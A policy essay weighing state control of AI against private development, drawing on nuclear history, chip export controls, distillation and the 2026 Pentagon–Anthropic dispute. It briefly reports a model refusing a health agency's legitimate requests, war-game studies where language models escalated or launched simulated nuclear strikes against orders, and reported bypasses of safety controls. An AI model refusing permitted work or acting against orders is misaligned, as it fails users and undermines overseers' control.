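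A second R Street essay uses three European examples to argue against OpenAI's 5% offer, but only the first is strong. In 2015 the French government spent about $1.3 billion on extra Renault shares to defeat a proposal from the company's board, which shows that a minority stake can bring real control. The essay also blames Germany's slow broadband on the government's stake in Deutsche Telekom and contrasts Germany with Scandinavia, but the Swedish and Norwegian governments kept large stakes in their national telephone companies too. The third example is Airbus, where French and German leaders bargained over job cuts after the A380 airliner fell two years behind schedule. Airbus is weak evidence of stagnation, however, because it also became Boeing's only serious rival, as the essay concedes.

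Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, add a legal objection to Sanders's bill. The Constitution forbids the government to take private property without just compensation, and they think the transfer would still be a taking even if it were called a tax. They also doubt that the "voluntary" deals would be voluntary, since the government controls the companies' contracts, permits and antitrust cases. A government that owned part of an AI company might also hesitate to enforce rules that would lower the company's share price. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, reply that critics like these overlook the civic benefits of public ownership.

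### Rules without ownership

Some people take a position between nationalizing AI and leaving it to the market, and their model is nuclear regulation rather than weapons programs. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has suggested an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Altman has suggested one to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Meet the Bulletin's new editor-in-chief, Sharon Weinberger* (2024).

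Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, who study competition with China, prefer the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let companies own reactors. In *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025), they argue that the act combined private development with one clear federal regulator, and that this combination helped America lead in both civilian and military nuclear technology for generations. They implicitly accept that the 1946 monopoly was too strict, but deny that central control is harmful in itself.

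The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is a better model than the 1946 act, but those who cite it in the debate over AI judge it too favorably. The US government kept ownership of all enriched uranium for another ten years, and the nuclear power industry, which they describe as a lasting success, stopped getting new reactor orders about twenty years after the law passed.

Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, thinks the analogy between AI and fission "breaks down rather quickly". But he believes some of the Manhattan Project's plants and laboratories, which passed to the AEC and eventually to the Department of Energy, could help the government with AI.

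The most detailed plan of this kind comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for a law on the most advanced models:

- Developers must assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders must test and audit them.
- Independent evaluators must work inside the companies, with access like an employee's.
- A speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design ever better AI systems. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
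- The government must be able to set the pace of development, and to block a training run it considers too risky.

Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, and wants to keep export controls on China. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic has started to follow some of the principles voluntarily and has disclosed a delay in training.

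This plan is licensing with a strong veto. The companies would keep their models, staff and customers, and the government would not own a scarce material that it had to ration between military and civilian uses. That would mostly prevent the plan from favouring weapons in the way the AEC's monopoly did. The plan would deliberately slow civilian AI by a stated amount. Thierer's worry about capture applies more than the worry about weapons, because the head of a leading company is proposing rules that a small competitor might find hard to meet.

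Mowshowitz (2026) makes the opposite complaint in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that companies should remain liable for the harm they cause. But he considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and objects that the company is racing to build superintelligence.

Two other proposals bear on whether control should be national. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2025 that private companies should develop human-level AI under government rules but sell shares to investors worldwide, giving other countries a stake in the result and less reason to race. In 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought tentatively argued against merging Western countries' AI efforts into one project, mainly because that would concentrate too much power. They were unsure whether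 it would make a race with China better or worse.

### What researchers take from nuclear history

Scholars use the precedent differently from columnists. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them by the problem they address: the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

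The first two groups have the most to say about leakage. The philosopher Toby Ord examines Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concludes that even security as tight as that at Los Alamos would leave rival AI teams close behind. A country that counted on a long secret lead to make its AI safe would have very little time to do so. Other researchers look for an AI equivalent of fissile material and settle on advanced computer chips, which are physical objects from a few suppliers. The "Chips for Peace" proposal, named after Eisenhower's programme, would have countries regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits and restrict chip supplies to countries that refuse to join.

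In the third group, many authors consider the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model and then explain why it would not work, because inspectors can weigh uranium, while software is easy to copy and hard to detect. Those who write about domestic safety are more hopeful. Several treat the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a possible model, and one recommends making AI developers prove in advance that their risks are below a fixed threshold, as nuclear operators must.

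None of the lessons Hatz reports is that strict control held back civilian nuclear technology. The omission matters most in the work on domestic safety, where researchers recommend as a model for AI the same regulator that the Breakthrough Institute blames for the collapse of American reactor building. They may be right, since the case against the regulator is far from proved, but they ought to consider whether a similar one might hold back civilian uses of AI.

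The gap may partly reflect how Hatz searched. She included only works focused on AI's risks or governance, and her example search terms include "arms control" and "nonproliferation" but not "nuclear power". She could easily have missed an economist's paper on the AEC and the electricity industry.

Hatz defends the analogy against the objection that AI and nuclear technology are too different to compare. In her view, most researchers don't need the two to be alike. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn what not to do, or use the ambitious plans of 1946 to show that governments can at least discuss radical ideas. This is a fair defence of the work she reviews, but it doesn't cover Jennings or Erwin, who each predict what a government monopoly would do to AI. The AEC's record supports either prediction only if the causes that operated in 1946 would operate again.

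## Do the conditions that made the nuclear case hold for AI?

The AEC put bombs ahead of power stations under specific conditions. When Congress created the agency, the bomb already existed and the nuclear power industry did not. Bombs and reactors needed the same scarce uranium-235, and secrecy kept outsiders from judging how the agency divided it. AI's military and civilian uses developed in a different order, and the conditions of scarcity and secrecy hold only partly for AI.

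### Which users came first

OpenAI released ChatGPT in autumn 2022, and it gained a million users in days and 100 million in months (Klyman and Piliero, *AI and the A-bomb*, 2024). American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's main model, only since 2024 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). With fission, military use came first. American bombs destroyed two cities in 1945, eleven years before Calder Hall supplied electricity to the public.

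Companies also build nearly all the models. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable models from companies in 2023 and two from governments. Defence agencies paid for much early AI research, but the armed forces are now trying to catch up with the public, which the AEC never had to do. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told national security agencies to adopt the most advanced commercial models and close the "capability gap" between what the public can use and what the agencies have.

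In 1947 there was no nuclear power industry, so a state monopoly could only keep one from starting. AI already has users and sellers, and both would fight a monopoly that took it away from them. The chemical industry got light inspections partly because it was already large when governments wrote the rules, and AI companies have the same advantage.

A US government order has already led to civilians losing access to AI models. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic shut off two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer. The Commerce Department had barred the company from giving any foreign national access, and Fortune (2026) reported that this included foreigners living in the United States and some of Anthropic's own staff. The company evidently could not separate Americans from everyone else, so Americans lost the models too. Export limits on encryption had a similar effect in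 the 1990s, when many Americans ended up with the version of Netscape's browser that had weak encryption.

The government did not publish the order or its reasons. Anthropic said that officials were worried about reported ways to bypass the models' safety controls, but that these weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that the legal basis was probably a 2018 law on exports. The law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for anything that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but a ban covering every foreigner was unprecedented.

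Anthropic announced newer versions of both models in November, so the public did not lose such models permanently. The order may also have prevented some harm if the safety controls were easy to bypass, but outsiders can't judge that while the order remains secret. It is still the clearest case so far of state control cutting off civilian AI, and the government imposed it by letter, without owning the models.

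### Chips and uranium

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to fissile material. The American company Nvidia dominates the design of the most advanced ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their production, using machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that chips are still not equivalent to plutonium or enriched uranium, because Chinese companies can eventually learn to make advanced ones, and better software can reduce the number a developer needs.

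The contrast between the nuclear case and AI is weaker than the essay suggests. General Groves thought scarce uranium ore would hold the Soviet Union back for twenty years, but the Soviets built a bomb in four. Fissile material is hard to get mainly because enrichment plants and reactors are expensive, difficult to build and easy to notice, which is also true of chip factories.

A bigger difference is that reactors and bombs use up uranium-235, whereas a chip that analyses satellite pictures for the army can later run a hospital's software. Factories also make more chips every year. Civilians would therefore lose less from rationing than they did in 1947, unless the armed forces wanted a large share of the chips.

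National security agencies would almost certainly be served first. The Defense Production Act already lets the president put defence orders ahead of civilian ones. In the June memorandum, Trump also asked for a plan to give every national security agency enough computing power, including new high-security facilities. A memorandum on national security would not be expected to promise chips to universities, but an agency that owned all the chips would have to choose between universities and the security agencies, and only the security agencies could appeal to the president about the needs of a war.

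Military demand for computing power might also never level off. By 1964 the weapons programme no longer needed all the fissile material the AEC could make, and an old bomb still deters an enemy. With AI, as AI Frontiers points out, military value rises gradually with performance, so last year's model may lose to this year's. If an agency rationed computing power, civilian users could therefore fare worse than they did under the AEC.

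The main harm from strict state control of AI might be lost investment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 100 units of computing power. If private investors expand it by 50% a year, it has about 338 units after three years. If rationing deters them and the stock grows by only 10% a year, it has 133. Even if the armed forces take a fifth of the larger stock, civilians still have 270 units, about twice the entire smaller stock. A government could pay for the expansion itself, as the AEC paid for its enrichment plants, but it would probably build for its existing customer, the armed forces.

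### What export controls on chips have done

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. There is good evidence that these limits are only partly effective. AI Frontiers cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips, and Klyman and Piliero write that Nvidia itself repeatedly found ways around the rules.

Chinese companies have also built strong models. The preprint *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) lists three separate families of them, from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and reports that by early 2026 most of the leading reasoning models that anyone could download were Chinese. DeepSeek's design saves computing power by using only 37 billion of its model's 671 billion parameters at a time, or about 6%. A developer short of chips has good reason to look for such savings.

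Grogan concludes that expensive training no longer protects the leading companies, partly because DeepSeek reported a training cost of less than $6 million. That figure covers a final training run and excludes the earlier research and failed experiments. The best American models have also kept improving since he wrote, and the best Chinese ones remain some months behind.

Nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have built with all the chips they wanted, so the controls may account for much of that gap or very little of it. According to AI Frontiers, the controls do buy time, and the useful question is what to do with it. A chip that could train a military model could also train a medical one, so a rule based on a chip's power restricts Chinese hospitals and universities along with the army.

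Customers in friendly countries have also seen that they can lose access to American models. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Indian developers lost Anthropic's two models overnight in June, and that the French company Mistral has been building its own defence models. Alcatel built satellites without American parts because of the same kind of worry. If more customers look for substitutes, American controls will gradually cover less of the technology.

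### Copying a model by using it

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. A spy who stole reactor drawings in 1947 still had to find the uranium and build the reactor.

Rivals can copy part of a model's ability without stealing its weights through distillation, which means asking a strong model large numbers of questions and training their own model on its answers. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as standard practice. It is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use by competitors. According to Reuters, one US official said the US government considers distillation the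 main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Trump's June memorandum tells agencies to help companies resist distillation by sharing intelligence, testing the companies' security and helping to vet their staff. This leaves the companies in charge and lets them keep selling their products.

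A stricter government would face a conflict between protecting AI models and selling them. The AEC had no such conflict with nuclear power, because it could have sold electricity to every household in America without giving away a secret. People can partly copy an AI model by using it, and the surest way to stop them is to stop selling it. A state monopoly that cared most about leakage would therefore have a strong reason to keep its best models from the public. This probably would not work for long, because the Chinese developers can also do their own research.

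### The same model for soldiers and civilians

Klyman and Piliero think nuclear technology has a much clearer line between peaceful and military use than AI does. A country can run power reactors on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium. They go too far in saying that separating plutonium has no peaceful purpose, since France does it to make reactor fuel. But inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and they have nothing comparable to measure in an AI model. A model that helps scientists design a drug might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

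Anthropic has also had to separate users it could trust with dangerous information from everyone else, and some of the trusted users were civilians. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users with fewer restrictions than the commercial version. That same year the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, used the commercial version. The model refused some requests from the agency's staff, who needed looser rules, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

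This overlap makes the kind of lock-in that Cowan described less likely. Utilities adopted a reactor design that Rickover had chosen to suit submarines. But an army that buys a general-purpose model pays for many of the same abilities that a law firm would, so military money is less likely to steer the technology away from what civilians want.

Grogan disagrees and predicts that a classified military branch of AI will split permanently from the commercial one, with different data and different rules. But current policy, set out in the June memorandum, is that agencies should adapt commercial or freely available models, and may develop their own where commercial ones do not meet their security or mission needs. If agencies came to develop most of their models themselves, Grogan's prediction would be more convincing.

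The overlap also makes it hard to suppress military uses of AI without restricting civilian ones. The chemical weapons treaty manages this for chemicals by checking quantities, but inspectors at a data centre would find the same model being used for both military and civilian questions.

### Can the government classify AI research?

Congress made nuclear information secret from the moment of its creation, and some people want a similar rule for AI. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider such a rule sound policy but expect it to run into trouble in court. Their main concern is prior restraint, a government order forbidding someone to publish. American courts presume that such orders violate the right to free speech.

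| What the government might restrict | How courts would probably treat it, according to Mark and Scher |
|---|---|
| Academic papers on AI | As a prior restraint, legal only if publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage |
| Research inside companies | In the same way, though commercial speech may get less protection |
| The release of finished models | As a licensing scheme, legal with clear standards, prompt decisions and a right to go to court |
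| A model's weights | Probably not as speech, because they instruct a machine and do not express ideas between people |

In 1971 the Supreme Court let the New York Times publish the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not shown that publication was dangerous enough to justify blocking it. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped that case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court ruled on whether information can be "born secret", or classified from the moment it exists.

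The judge in the Progressive case knew what a nuclear weapon could do. Mark and Scher point out that the government would have no such proof of what AI could do, and they see no clear precedent for banning publication because of a speculative danger, even one that threatens human survival.

Government ownership would get around much of this. A government can impose secrecy on its own employees and contractors as a condition of the job, as GCHQ did with the inventors of public-key cryptography. If it nationalized the leading AI companies, it could classify most of the important research without winning a case like the one against The Progressive. Of the forms of control under discussion, nationalization could bring AI closest to the nuclear secrecy of 1946.

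Secrecy can arise without a law, though. In 1940 Leo Szilard and other physicists chose to withhold some results, including a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. AI companies also keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons. A private industry can therefore also shut out critics and small competitors, although its employees can leave and take their knowledge to a rival.

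### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows what can happen when the state is only a customer.

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That summer it also announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's terms already allowed the armed forces to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations. They ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person deciding each time. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly what the Pentagon did with its model.

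In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new clause allowing it to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons on its own, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans.

Some experiments support the first point. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes war games in which language models played national leaders. In one study, all five models escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly. In a later study of 12 models, some launched simulated nuclear strikes against orders. Both studies used older models, and behavior in a simulation with nothing at stake may not predict how models would behave in a real weapons system.

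On February 24, 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare the company a risk to the military supply chain and bar it from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The judge in California later observed that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. Amodei refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do any business with it.

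Government lawyers later retreated from the broadest version of the ban. They told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the legal briefing *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On August 27 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. Officials had justified their actions in a single four-page memorandum. Its main argument was that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door after the Pentagon installed it, but officials had since backed away from that claim. The court added that the Pentagon could still buy its AI from someone else.

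On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority thought Hegseth was responsible for weighing the risks of new technology and had stayed within his powers, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, read the law as covering suppliers that might sabotage a product, not a contractor that openly insisted on its own terms. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Constantin reports that by September the Pentagon had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models.

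Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a reasonable argument for the Pentagon's side that a supplier creates uncertainty for the armed forces if it keeps control over lawful uses of a system they depend on. Few people would want a company to be able to switch off a soldier's equipment during a battle, but Anthropic could not do this, and it had offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers.

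### Does military use need state ownership?

The dispute is good evidence that a government can steer a private technology towards military use. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, whereas Anthropic raised $30 billion from investors in February 2026. Yet the company told the appeals court that the government's actions could cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in cancelled contracts. The Pentagon's influence came more from its power to scare off other customers than from its own spending. Hegseth also told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such objections.

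The US government has since turned its demands into general policy. In the June memorandum, Trump ordered agencies to make sure no company can disable, degrade or substantially change an AI system without government approval if the armed forces rely on it. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly depart from the policy, although they can grant temporary exceptions. The Council on Foreign Relations describes this approach as a substitute for building the best models, which the government cannot do itself, and notes that it rewards companies with lucrative contracts and help with security.

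The memorandum also requires the Pentagon to revise its main directive on autonomous weapons. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thinks the revision could radically change how the United States uses AI in war. Trump included a ban on unlawful surveillance and made commanders responsible for civil liberties, but the privacy group EPIC dismisses such language as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

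Military use is spreading through other channels too. Fujimoto and Benz report that defence contractors such as Anduril and Lockheed Martin have formed partnerships with AI companies and sell software that assigns tasks to drones and suggests targets. The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone programmes. It is due to begin operating on October 1, 2027, according to an internal memo reported by DefenseScoop.

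Military use of AI is growing, but it is too early to call it entrenched. Lasting institutions are appearing, including the new command, secure computing centres and a planned reserve of AI experts. Military budgets for AI models still look small beside the commercial market. The armed forces have no head start yet, since they are still trying to get what the public already has.

### A state project or a private race

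Opponents of nationalization can point to the events of 2026. The same government that would run a state AI project demanded unrestricted military use of Claude, punished Anthropic for refusing, and cut off civilian access to two models by secret order. If it had owned the models, it would not have needed to threaten anyone. Anthropic sued twice and won once, and the case made its emails with the Pentagon public. Under state control of nuclear technology, Daniels could only complain when the AEC dropped his reactor, and American voters waited decades to learn the size of the nuclear stockpile.

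The same events also support those who fear a private race. Private ownership kept Claude from unrestricted military use for a few months, and then the Pentagon took its work elsewhere. Companies that compete for government contracts have a reason to drop their remaining limits, and even Anthropic dropped most of its own. A supplier can't oversee the armed forces if it can't see how they use its model. A public agency with civilian leaders and a duty to report to Congress might do better, although the AEC had both and still put weapons first.

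The 2026 evidence against the idea that private ownership keeps AI out of military hands is stronger than the evidence that a state project would be safer. It also suggests that a government can use its existing export powers to cut off civilian users, so the limits on those powers may matter more than whether AI is publicly or privately owned.

Some future developments would help separate the two worries. Critics of a state project would have a strong case if, after the government took charge of computing power, civilian users waited longer for chips or new models while the military share kept rising after an emergency had passed. Ownership would look like the wrong thing to worry about if companies with no government owner abandoned their limits on military use one after another and came to depend on defence contracts for much of their income.

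If Trump's proposal for the government to take stakes in some AI companies goes ahead, researchers could roughly test whether those companies shift towards military work faster than the ones that stay independent. They would have to allow for the chance that the government chose the companies already most willing to work with it.
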